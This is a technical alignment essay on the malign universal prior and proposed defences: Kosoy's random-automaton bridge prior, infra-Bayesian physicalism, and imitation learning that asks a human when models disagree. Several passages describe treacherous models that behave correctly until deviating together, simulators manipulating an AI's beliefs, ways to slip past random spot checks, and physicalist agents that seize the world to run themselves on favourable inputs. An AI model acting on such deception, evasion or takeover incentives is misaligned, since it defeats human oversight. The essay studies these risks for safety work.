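Simulated agents can concentrate on users whose reference machine gives the agents' universe a short description. A commenter under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* suggests that some civilisations may make themselves easy targets. People build universal machines out of whatever their physics makes easy, and such a machine may need more bits to describe their own universe than someone else's. Agents in the universe with the shorter description could work out which civilisations have this disadvantage.

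Designers might respond by choosing a machine on which human concepts have short descriptions. Cohen considered a machine whose programs are English descriptions, because English is very good at describing events in human civilisation. Such a machine would shorten the intended map. But English is also good at describing simulated agents. Cohen needed only one sentence to specify the approximation of quantum mechanics that life in the Game of Life would probably devise.

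The designers of a universal machine also can't make the rival bridge as long as they like. If the rival takes 165 bits on some other machine, and an interpreter for that machine takes 1,000 bits on the designers' machine, the rival takes at most 1,165 bits on the designers' machine. To raise this limit, the designers need a machine on which interpreters for even simple languages are long, and the intended map would probably be longer on that machine too.

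### Limits that make the choice of machine permanent

Neth's dilemma, that computable priors need not converge as the ideal ones do, applies to every prior with a cap on running time.

Two ideal priors built on different machines give zero probability to the same sequences of data, which makes their predictions converge. A computable prior p, however, always gives zero probability to some computable sequence. Putnam's construction produces one by starting with a 0 and repeatedly adding whichever next bit is less likely under p. Each added bit has at most a 50% chance under p, so the probability of the whole sequence shrinks to zero. Another computable prior may give the same sequence a positive probability.

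When two priors disagree in this way, their predictions may never converge. Neth cites a theorem by Nielsen and Stewart that at least one of the priors must give some probability to *polarisation*, in which shared evidence moves the two priors towards complete disagreement. Designers could require all acceptable priors to rule out the same sequences, but they would then be assuming more about the world than that it is computable.

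A cap on program length can exclude a hypothesis on one machine but not on another. Suppose two designers both admit programs of up to 1,000 bits but measure length on different machines. A program that just meets the limit on the first machine may need an interpreter to run on the second, which puts it over the limit. If no program within the limit on the second machine makes the same predictions, the second designer's prior gives the hypothesis zero weight, and no amount of data can raise it.

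Under a cap on computation strict enough to exclude simulated universes, even an endless supply of webcam data may never outweigh the choice of machine. This weakens bridge rules but changes little for translation maps, whose calibration data are limited anyway.

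## Can the prior be changed so that long bridge rules carry no penalty?

Much of the simulated agents' advantage comes from the bits that the intended hypothesis needs to specify its bridge rule. Kosoy has proposed two ways to avoid penalizing hypotheses for these bits. Early in 2021, she suggested giving every hypothesis a large allowance of bits for its bridge rule in advance. Later that year, she and Appel published a theory of agents whose hypotheses contain no bridge rules.

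### A random machine as the bridge

The laws of physics probably have a short description but take an enormous amount of computation. A bridge rule needs little computation but may have a long description. Kosoy's first proposal therefore draws them from different distributions:

1. Draw a program from the universal prior. This program computes the physics.
2. Draw a number n from a distribution with a long tail, such as one that makes the probability of n proportional to n^(−1−α) for some small α.
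3. Draw a finite automaton with n states by filling in its transition table at random. The table gives the next state for each combination of current state and input symbol.
4. Feed the output of the physics program to the automaton. Whatever the automaton writes is the hypothesis's prediction of the agent's observations.

The constant α controls the size of the allowance. If α is 0.01, about half the probability goes to automata with more than 2¹⁰⁰ states. Honest and malign hypotheses both pass through an automaton drawn this way, so Kosoy expected simulated agents to lose the advantage of a short bridge rule.

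She acknowledged that the new prior is still a kind of simplicity prior, and that its weights differ from the universal prior's by at most a constant factor. But the simulators' lead is also a constant factor, so a change of this size could remove it. She thought it should be possible to prove that two agents in the same universe, with this prior and roughly the same information, reach similar beliefs as α approaches zero, but she did not give a proof.

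### The giant universe

Christiano had considered a similar scheme and found a problem with it. A short program can run all possible programs side by side, a few steps at a time. If long bridge rules carry no penalty, a bridge rule can pick any one of these computations out of the combined output. Complicated laws of physics are then penalized no more than simple ones, because the bridge rule specifies them.

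Kosoy replied that her bridge rules are not free. To pick out the output of one n-bit program, the bridge needs a particular automaton with about n states. Suppose that the random automaton has m states and reads bits. Each of the n states has two outgoing transitions, and all 2n of them must lead to the right place, which has probability m⁻²ⁿ. There are about mⁿ ways to position the n states among the m. The chance that the random automaton contains the required one is therefore

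m! / (m − n)! · m⁻²ⁿ ≈ m⁻ⁿ.

This is far below 2⁻ⁿ, the weight the universal prior gives the n-bit program directly. For a 100-bit program and an automaton with 1,000 states, the route through the bridge takes about 1,000 bits instead of 100.

The reply deals with the giant universe, but the same formula applies to the honest bridge rule. Suppose the honest rule needs 100 states to find the camera, while the simulators' rule needs 10 to read their channel. In a random automaton with 1,000 states, the honest rule has a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁴ and the simulators' rule about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The simulators' rule is then favored by about 900 bits, because a large random table contains simple rules far more often than complicated ones. A larger automaton would widen the gap.

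Designers could instead give equal weight to every distinct rule that an automaton of a certain size can carry out. The camera's rule would then get the same weight as the simulators' rule. But so would the rule that picks one computation out of the giant universe, and Christiano's objection would apply again. The prior has to avoid penalizing the camera's rule without letting a bridge rule specify the physics, and neither version does both.

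### Matching the simulators' reasoning

Christiano was wary of any attempt to write down the right universal prior, because simulators have other advantages besides short bridge rules and could exploit any fault the designers missed. The prior only has to keep the simulators' advantage manageable, so it need not be perfect, but he still found the approach frightening.

Christiano preferred to make the predictor reason as well as any simulator inside its hypotheses. If simulators make the anthropic update, for example, the predictor should also give more weight to being in a situation that matters, without assuming that anyone is simulating it. Cohen's direct program makes this update, but Christiano wanted the predictor to also match insights that its designers had not anticipated. He thought an AI that reasoned less well than the simulators in its hypotheses would be in trouble for other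 reasons too.

Kosoy at first doubted that this was necessary. She argued that if our laws of physics had a much shorter description as part of a malign simulation, we would almost certainly be in one, and we would have bigger problems than AI. Christiano answered that the simplest program for making good predictions on a given computer probably identifies the parts of reality that matter and concentrates on them, which doesn't mean that reality itself is organised around those parts. Kosoy later added a note saying she had been wrong.

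Nobody has written an algorithm that matches the simulators in general. Kosoy pointed out that a malign hypothesis is itself an efficient program that models two universes, its own and its target, so efficient programs can evidently compare hypotheses. Christiano replied that the simulators have an easier task because they can consider a short list of possibilities, while the predictor has to search widely enough to include the truth. Kosoy hoped to show that a search that finds the simulators' hypothesis also finds the hypotheses the simulators are considering, including the true one. She had no proof, and finding the true hypothesis would not by itself give it enough weight.

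Better reasoning about which decisions matter would do little to protect an agent from a rival bridge. The bridge's inhabitants need no insight that the agent lacks, because their advantage comes from having a short description and from answering questions that nobody checks.

### A universe described from outside

Kosoy and Appel's theory, *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, starts from an objection to agents that state every hypothesis in terms of their own inputs. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy imagines someone throwing a towel over an AI's camera. The AI might wonder whether the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels are black. Stated in terms of pixels, that rule adds only a few bits to ordinary physics, but stated in terms of particles, it would be extremely long because it would have to single out one camera from everything in the universe.

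A physicalist agent describes the universe from outside and then looks for itself there. Each of its hypotheses is a joint belief about two things:

- **Physical states (Φ):** the possible histories of the universe. Each hypothesis can describe them in its own terms, such as atoms or quantum fields.
- **Computations (Γ):** the possible ways of assigning an output to every program. The agent can't work out all these outputs, so it is uncertain about them too.

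The two are connected. If someone runs a program on a laptop, the number on the screen should match the program's output.

The agent also needs *Knightian uncertainty*, meaning it keeps a set of probability distributions without saying how likely each one is. It chooses the policy with the best expected result under the least favourable distribution in the set. It needs this uncertainty because the theory depends on how the world would look if a program's output were different, which an agent already certain of the output can't consider. With ordinary probabilities, the theory would imply that nearly every program is always running.

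### How the agent finds itself

The *bridge transform* determines which programs a universe runs by comparing what the physical world would look like for each possible output of a program. If the output makes no difference to the world, there is no reason to think the universe runs the program. If each output would lead to a visibly different world, the universe definitely runs it.

Some cases fall in between. Suppose a lamp is red with probability 90% if a program outputs 0 and 30% if it outputs 1, and is otherwise blue. The two distributions overlap by 30% on red and 10% on blue, 40% in total. According to a theorem of Kosoy and Appel, the universe then runs the program with probability at least 60%.

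An agent can apply this test to its own source code, a program that takes a history of observations and actions and returns the next action. Suppose it wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It compares the case where its program raises the left arm on seeing a red room with the case where its program raises the right arm. If the hypothesis describes different physical worlds in these two cases, then the universe runs the agent's program with a red room as input. The hypothesis therefore predicts a red room, although it contains no rule for turning particles into pixels.

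Simulators can still run the agent's program in their own universe, but this no longer saves them the bits that a bridge rule would add. They also gain nothing from running it many times. Kosoy told Filan that the number of copies isn't well defined, since it's unclear whether a computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors contains one copy of a program or two. In Wei Dai's scenario, the simulators' 40-bit lead came entirely from running a trillion reconstructions, so a physicalist agent would not give them that lead.

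The theory also limits how much simulators could manipulate the agent by starting its program partway through a made-up history. When a physicalist agent compares policies, it takes responsibility only for situations that follow from a continuous history in which it made its own earlier choices. Without this restriction, it could never trust its memory and so could never learn.

### Theorems and conjectures

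Kosoy and Appel proved that the bridge transform always exists and preserves the agent's original beliefs about physics and computation. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, a physicalist agent evaluates its policies the same way as an ordinary agent if a sharp boundary separates the agent from its environment. One assumption is that programs on the agent's computer are not entangled with the agent's behaviour, as a simulation of the agent would be. These results cover finite sets of programs and physical states.

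The 2021 work does not prove that a physicalist agent learns well. Kosoy told Filan that the theory should at least guarantee that if the agent can learn which universe it is in from a harmless experiment, it will do about as well as if it had known from the start. The work also does not define the simplicity prior over physicalist hypotheses.

Kosoy conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe would have to agree, since none of them gives its own viewpoint a special status. If true, this would exclude the simulators' attack. The conjecture resembles the economist Robert Aumann's agreement theorem, which says that two rational people with the same prior can't knowingly continue to disagree. Agents that instead state their hypotheses in terms of their own inputs don't really share a prior, because each prior is about different inputs, so an AI can become convinced that it is in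 a simulation while its programmers, who have the same evidence, do not.

Agreement wouldn't guarantee correctness, and it would include the programmers only if they also reasoned as physicalists. Kosoy doubts that people do. She has sketched a variant in which the AI gives its user's viewpoint a special status instead of its own, which brings back bridge rules and their penalty. The AI could come to believe an improbable simulation hypothesis, but the user would find the same hypothesis convincing. Kosoy doesn't count this as a failure of alignment, because the two still agree. But both could be open to the same manipulation.

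In their original work, Kosoy and Appel claim less than the conjecture would establish. They say simulators can still attack a physicalist agent, but that malign hypotheses are no longer overwhelmingly more probable than the true one.

### Values as facts about computations

Kosoy and Appel also considered how to carry a utility function from one model of physics to another. One option is to attach a translation map to each hypothesis, from its physical states to the states over which the agent's values are defined. They rejected this option because it has the weaknesses of a bridge rule. Simulators could encode a description of the target universe, expressed in the terms the agent cares about, in the microscopic states of their own universe. The map needed to extract this description would be short.

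This remark extends the malign-prior argument from predictions to values, but only for an agent that chooses its world model and translation map together.

The alternative is to define value in terms of computations, which every hypothesis describes in the same way. The agent's loss function (lower is better) depends on what programs output and on which programs the universe runs. To define a diamond maximiser, the programmers choose a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a clear meaning, such as a model of classical atoms, and write it as a program that calculates how the atoms move. A history full of diamond counts as real if the universe runs the calculation that produces it. The agent keeps the same loss function when it adopts quantum physics. The bridge transform then determines which of the classical model's histories the quantum universe contains.

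Kosoy and Appel worked this out in detail for an agent that wants gliders in the Game of Life. A patch of the game's history counts as real if it includes every earlier cell that affected it and the universe runs the calculations that lead from earlier cells to later ones. The agent scores a universe by its best real patch and assumes the worst about everything the patch leaves open. Kosoy and Appel could not yet extend the method to theories of physics that involve chance.

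It is harder to say what happens when the old theory is wrong. Kosoy and Appel suggest leaving the unknown parts of a rough theory open, as Knightian uncertainty. A commenter asked for evidence that this turns rough models of physics into usable loss functions. In the corridor, for example, no map between the two versions respects every step, so the new corridor can match the old model's calculations only for parts of its history. A classical theory of atoms also gets some things wrong, and it isn't clear how much of a quantum universe would count as running it.

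Even when the method works, it changes the agent's goal. Kosoy accepts that a physicalist agent doesn't distinguish between a thing and a simulation of it. A diamond maximiser could therefore be satisfied with a computer that simulates a world full of diamond, though its programmers probably wanted real diamond. This also makes it harder to defend an agent by having it disregard the possibility that it is being simulated, because an agent that values simulated diamond as highly as any other can't dismiss simulators who offer to simulate some.

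### The monotonicity principle

The original theory restricts what an agent can want. The bridge transform can show that a universe runs a program, but it can never rule out that the universe also runs others, because a finer description of physics might always reveal one, for example in some structure smaller than quantum fields. An agent that wanted a program not to run would assume the worst, that the program is running, and so would never see any benefit in stopping it.

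The loss function must therefore never increase when the universe runs more programs. Kosoy calls this the *monotonicity principle*. Suppose that an agent cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room, and that L is its loss. Then

L(neither) ≥ L(red) ≥ L(both) and L(neither) ≥ L(green) ≥ L(both).

Seeing nothing has to be the worst outcome, even if the agent hates green rooms. More generally, the destruction of the universe is the worst possibility, and adding a separate world can never make things worse, however much suffering it contains. Most people would reject both conclusions.

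Kosoy and Appel argued that an AI using the closest permitted version of a person's loss function would probably still do well. It would make a mistake if it had to choose between total destruction and something even worse, but by then something would already have gone badly wrong. They also warned that they might have overlooked some dangers.

Kosoy later identified several dangers in combining the theory with other safety methods. In *debate*, for example, two AIs argue against each other, and if one's loss is L, the other's is −L. The principle allows both losses only if L is constant, which would give neither debater anything to argue for. She expects physicalist debaters to cooperate instead, taking over the world so that each can run its own program with the input "I won the debate". An AI rewarded for accurate forecasts would have a similar incentive to take over and run itself on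 inputs that show its forecasts coming true.

She concluded that using physicalism to stop simulators is counterproductive for most safety methods, and that the AI would have to learn its user's values instead. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes a hypothesised method of this kind, Physicalist Superimitation.

### The 2025 revision

A revised version of the theory, published in April 2025, removes the monotonicity principle. It replaces the bridge transform with a *conservative* one, which assumes that a universe doesn't run a program unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must. The agent can then believe that certain programs are not running and prefer that they not run, so a loss function can treat a life of suffering as worse than no life.

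The revision includes proofs that the new transform always produces a consistent belief about which programs run, and that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. The transform can also produce every such belief. The revision makes debaters with opposite goals possible again. But a forecaster still seems to have an incentive to run itself on favourable inputs, because that incentive comes from valuing computations wherever they happen.

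The new transform loses a useful property of the old one. Under the old transform, if an agent narrowed its beliefs about physics and computation, its beliefs about which programs run could only become narrower too. Under the new transform, this fails for a universe with one possible physical state and a program with two possible outputs. An agent that knows nothing about the output concludes that the universe doesn't run the program. If the agent then rules out one output, it concludes that the universe does run the program, which its earlier beliefs had excluded.

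In 2021, Kosoy and Appel considered a similar way to escape monotonicity, but expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. Kosoy still thinks an agent can learn that a program is running, but can't confidently learn that a program isn't running. The 2025 revision describes the lack of a learning theory as the biggest gap in physicalism.

### Bridge rules or translation maps?

The random automaton was designed for bridge rules, but designers could also use one as a translation map from a fixed world model. This would almost eliminate rival bridges that simulate their own universe. Even an eight-by-eight grid in the Game of Life has 2⁶⁴ configurations, and an automaton that simulated them all would need a state for each. By Kosoy's formula, such an automaton would take more than 10²¹ bits to specify. However, the automaton could still read answers that simulators had already written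 in the world model.

The intended map would also be long, taking at least 20 million bits by the same formula if it needs a million states. A camera that sends a million bits a second delivers that much data in 20 seconds, so a bridge rule of this size could soon overcome its penalty. A label that picks one of four old states provides only two bits. The programmers would need about ten million labelled states to match the camera's 20 million bits, and the labels would have to cover the cases where the candidate maps disagree. A large allowance is therefore much less useful for translation maps than for bridge rules.

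Physicalism offers more protection. The programmers write down the computations that matter, and the agent uses the bridge transform to look for them in each hypothesis. Because the agent doesn't search for a short translation map, it can't choose a rival one.

The risk moves to the hypotheses themselves, which the agent still weighs by simplicity. The agent knows which inputs it has received, so its observations test what a hypothesis implies about the agent's own program, but they may not test whether distant matter runs the diamond calculation. Two hypotheses can agree about everything the agent sees and disagree about where the diamond is, and the agent would again favor the simpler one.

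Writing down the right computations is also much harder for human values than for diamond. Kosoy and Appel imagine basing the loss function on a theory of people that is implicit in the human brain. Nobody has extracted such a theory. An AI would also have trouble inferring it from behaviour, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that simplicity can't separate a person's values from their mistakes.

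## Does it help to keep several bridges and ask a human when they disagree?

An agent could keep several bridges, act where they agree and ask a person where they disagree. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) proved in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that, under certain assumptions, a method of this kind works for an AI that learns to imitate a person.

### Acting only where the likely models agree

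The AI, called the imitator, chooses actions in place of a person, called the demonstrator. Its hypotheses are models of how the demonstrator chooses, and it reweights them whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number.
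2. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept model gives, and takes the action with that probability.
3. If the kept models disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose one model of a driver assigns 90% to braking and 10% to steering, while another assigns 70% and 30%. The imitator brakes with probability 70%, steers with probability 10%, and asks the driver with probability 20%. If the first model is true, the total chance of steering is 12%, including the times the driver chooses it when asked. In general, if the true model is among those kept and the imitator asks with probability θ, each action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator in charge.

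Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated travel agent who picks restaurants for three clients. Each client wants a particular random mix of four features, such as a Michelin star, and leaves if the recommendations clearly don't match it. The imitator started with about half a million models of the agent. Over 32,768 time steps, which would include about 12,300 restaurant requests, it asked the agent 487 times on average. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

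### What the theorem guarantees

Let w be the true model's prior weight, A the number of possible actions and θₜ the probability of asking at step t. The main theorem states that

E[ Σₜ θₜ³ ] ≤ A · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12).

Because the sum is finite, questions become rare, but they may never stop. If θₜ were 1/√t, for example, the cubes would sum to about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and keep asking forever.

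A companion theorem shows that the true model stays among those kept at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w, so designers should set α well below w. If w is 2⁻¹⁰ and α is a hundredth of that, the imitator has at most a 1% chance of ever dropping the true model. With two actions, the bound on the sum is then about 5 × 10¹⁹. Each further bit in the true model's description multiplies the bound by about 16. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence a weakness and don't know whether it can be improved. The travel agent example suggests that the bound can be very loose.

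The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- The true model is one of the hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is often unrealistic for a human demonstrator.
- The designers can estimate w well enough to choose α. The paper offers no general way to do this.
- The demonstrator and the environment respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

Under these assumptions, events that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely with the imitator, even in a world that never restarts, where a single mistake can be permanent. But the upper limit on the imitator's risk shrinks far more slowly than the demonstrator's risk. With the figures above, the demonstrator's risk must be below about 10 to the power −1,600,000 for the published formula to give a limit below 1, even for a single step. The theorem shows that safe imitation is possible in principle,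 but the limit it gives is too weak to certify a real system.

### How many questions do treacherous models cause?

Cohen presented the result in a post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), where Christiano described a hard case. There are N equally weighted models of a person, only one of them correct, and N dangerous decisions. At one decision, all the wrong models output the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, one wrong model outputs something other than the right action. The imitator can't tell these decisions apart, because in each one a single model disagrees with all the rest, so it has to ask the human N times. The number of questions therefore grows like 1/w, where w is the correct model's weight, and Christiano thought w could be below 2 to the power −10¹⁴ for a model of a real person.

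Cohen replied that most wrong models are wrong in ordinary ways. If the imitator's first observation is a paragraph of text, at least half of the models will probably have predicted something else, and each such observation halves the number of competing models. Only models that can predict correctly, but deliberately fail to at some point, last longer.

Kosoy turned this into a simple algorithm for a person who deterministically answers 0 or 1. Let δ be a lower limit on the true model's weight and ε an upper limit on the total weight of malign models. The algorithm discards every model lighter than δ. It then adds up the weights of the surviving models that predict each answer, and gives an answer itself only if the survivors are unanimous or one side leads by more than ε. In the second case, the malign models can't have changed the result. Otherwise it asks. The number of questions is roughly

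log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ.

While ordinary models hold most of the weight, each question removes about half of the remaining weight, which gives the logarithm. After that, a question may remove only one malign model. Each malign model has a weight of at least δ, so there are at most ε/δ of them.

If ε is 2⁻²⁰ and δ is 2⁻³⁰, the total is about 1,044 questions. If δ is 2⁻¹²⁰, it is about 10³⁰, and a person who answered a billion questions a second would need 40 trillion years. Christiano thinks the ratio may be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, partly because of the size of the models. He argued that if they are a trillion bits long, it would not be surprising for the honest one to need 100 bits more than a treacherous one. He also expected the number of questions to grow with the square of the ratio if the person's answers are partly random, because treacherous models could then shift the probabilities slightly instead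 of making one clear error.

Cohen's best guess was again that the honest model is shorter, because it needs no rule for when to deviate. Christiano replied that part of a program can take more bits to specify than the whole. Cohen still rejects the wider argument in this setting. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) dispute Christiano's 2016 case and five other arguments that advanced imitators could cause human extinction.

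Cohen also noted that one question is enough to expose a single treacherous model, however much weight it has. Christiano answered that if one treacherous model is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, there should be around 2¹⁰⁰ others that are also shorter, since adding bits to the first produces more models. Cohen accepted this. But the added bits matter only if they change when the model deviates, because a single question removes all the models that deviate at the same time.

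### Running many models, and stopping all at once

Christiano further objected that training a neural network resembles a search for the single most probable hypothesis, and that efficient algorithms usually run only one. He also noted that an agent that had to consult every serious candidate might need ε/δ times as much computation. In the imitation method, the number of kept models can reach 1/α, which is 102,400 for the 10-bit example. Kosoy hoped to avoid this extra computation, for instance by training a second model to make the opposite prediction and seeing how much harder that is. In the same discussion, Kosoy suggested drawing bridge rules from random automata, which was meant to lower the ratio ε/δ but would not reduce the computation needed for a given ratio.

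The other problem is that asking takes time. Kosoy's algorithm assumes that asking is always safe, an assumption she said people should question. If many AI systems share the same doubts, they might all stop at once, and Christiano wasn't sure the world could safely wait. Kosoy proposed starting with a single AI project that works out how to organise the world, instead of trillions of robots that all need supervision.

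Christiano's earlier essay *human in the counterfactual loop* proposes a form of supervision that takes less human time. Whenever a system needs advice, it has a small chance, such as 0.001%, of consulting a person, and otherwise it acts on its prediction of what the person would have said. This works only if the predictions are trustworthy. When the hypotheses disagree about a dangerous action, the prediction could come from the same simulated agents that asking the person was meant to expose.

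### Keeping every map within k bits

No published work seems to apply this method to translation maps chosen by description length, so the rule and calculations that follow are new. The agent scores its maps with the two-part code and keeps every map within k bits of the lowest score. It carries out a plan only if the plan ranks first under all of these maps, and otherwise asks a person. A map that scores k bits above the lowest-scoring map has 2⁻ᵏ times its weight, so 2⁻ᵏ plays roughly the role of α.

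The closest precedent is a group of proposals from the Alignment Research Center's prize contest to train several reporters and require them to agree. The center objected that this helps only if at least one of the reporters is already a direct translator. It added that if training favours certain human simulators, a test of agreement will tend to favour them too.

Asking a human is also less reliable for translation than for imitation. An imitator's task is to match the demonstrator, so the demonstrator's choice is correct by definition. But a person who answers a question about translation can be mistaken, or the question may have no right answer.

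Both kinds of question arise in the corridor. Suppose the programmers have settled the translation of new squares 1, 2 and 5 only, and the agent checks its maps against nothing else. Three maps fit, if we ignore all others:

| New square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Length (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude rule: old square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 15 |
| Left map: old square | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 22 |
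| Right map: old square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 23 |

The agent moves only if its goal requires it. Suppose the goal is to stand at the right end, and the agent is on square 4. According to the crude rule, it has already arrived, but according to the other two maps, it has one more step to take. The agent asks a person, who can easily answer that square 4 isn't the right end because there is another square to its right.

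Now suppose the goal is to stand in the right half and the agent is on square 3. This is a success under the right map but not under the left map. No person can settle the matter, because the old corridor had no middle square. Someone could decide how to treat the middle square from now on, but that would be a new choice about the goal, not a translation of the old one. The agent could avoid the question by stepping to square 4, which is in the right half under every map. A less strict rule, which accepts any plan that is good enough under every map, would let it do so without asking.

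The answer about square 4 has to be binding, because if the agent only added it to the calibration data, the crude rule with an exception for that square would still be the shortest map. But one wrong binding answer can permanently remove the intended map.

### How large must k be?

In the corridor, the agent keeps the left map only if k is at least 7, and the right map only if k is at least 8. If k is 5, it keeps only the crude rule, so it never finds a disagreement, never asks a human, and stops one square short of the right end.

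In general, k must be at least the number of bits by which the intended map is longer than the shortest one. In the earlier illustration, a rival bridge that reuses the new world model takes 95 bits and the intended map, spelled out as rules, takes 1,000, so k must be at least 905. This is much worse than the 100 bits in Christiano's example. If honest translators are only 5 bits rarer than manipulators, a 100-bit program can produce the intended map, and a small k easily covers the 5-bit difference from the rival. But the 30-bit indirect map is 70 bits shorter than that program, so k must be at least 70.

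A large k also stops the short maps from helping the agent generalise. An exception added to the shortest map can give one state a different translation. With ten uncalibrated states and four old ones, naming the state and its new translation takes about 5.3 bits, plus a few for the instruction. If k is larger than this total, the agent keeps at least one map for every possible translation of every uncalibrated state, so it has to ask about any state whose translation could affect its choice.

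Naming an individual state takes far more bits in a detailed world model, but an exception can cover a whole class of states. A rule such as "if most of space is diamond, translate it as empty" might take a few dozen bits. The method therefore works best when the difference in length between the intended map and the shortest map is less than the length of the simplest harmful exception. A difference of 70 bits seems unlikely to meet that condition.

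Designers can't find the right k by watching how often the agent asks. An agent that never asks may have kept only good maps, or it may have dropped the intended one.

### When would simulated agents disagree?

Simulated agents have a reason to agree with the intended hypothesis until a decision matters to them. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen argued that many of them would deviate at the same valuable moments, so one question to the human would expose them all. Christiano thought competent agents would avoid moments when many others would deviate, because the imitator would be likely to ask then. He argued that if there are a billion such agents and the human will answer only a billion questions, the agents will do at least as much damage as the billionth-best opportunity allows.

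Cohen replied that the imitator doesn't have to guess which moments are dangerous, because any deviation triggers a question to the person. An agent might hope that others will deviate until the person loses patience, after which the operators would raise α and drop the true model. But the agents who deviate early sacrifice themselves and gain nothing, so Cohen expected few to do it. Evan Hubinger suggested that the agents could instead all predict correctly until the true model dropped out, and then deviate together. Cohen answered that if α is low enough, the companion theorem guarantees with high probability that the true model won't drop out.

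The same reasoning applies to a rival bridge as long as the agent has also kept the intended one. The inhabitants behind the rival bridge gain nothing by waiting, because the agent asks a human before acting on a plan the bridges disagree about. This improves on relying on calibration data alone.

The inhabitants would do better to agree with the intended map wherever a person can check the answer, and to mistranslate only states like the middle square, where no answer contradicts them. They could also mistranslate states in which a person would be fooled, as the indirect map does. In both cases, the agent asks at the right moment but may not get a useful answer.

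Requiring the bridges to agree also gives the simulators a veto. In imitation, a veto does little harm because the demonstrator then acts as usual. But an agent waiting for a translation may have nobody to act in its place, so simulators who benefit from delay could stop it by disagreeing.

Random checks can help when the agent has dropped the intended bridge. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano proposes labelling a random sample of decisions after the system has made them. If the system can't predict which decisions people will check, it can't behave well only on those. An agent could use such checks even when all its bridges agree, which might reveal that k is too small. But if people check 1% of decisions, a rival bridge that mistranslates a single decision has a 99% chance of escaping notice. Even if people check that decision, the agent has already acted on it.
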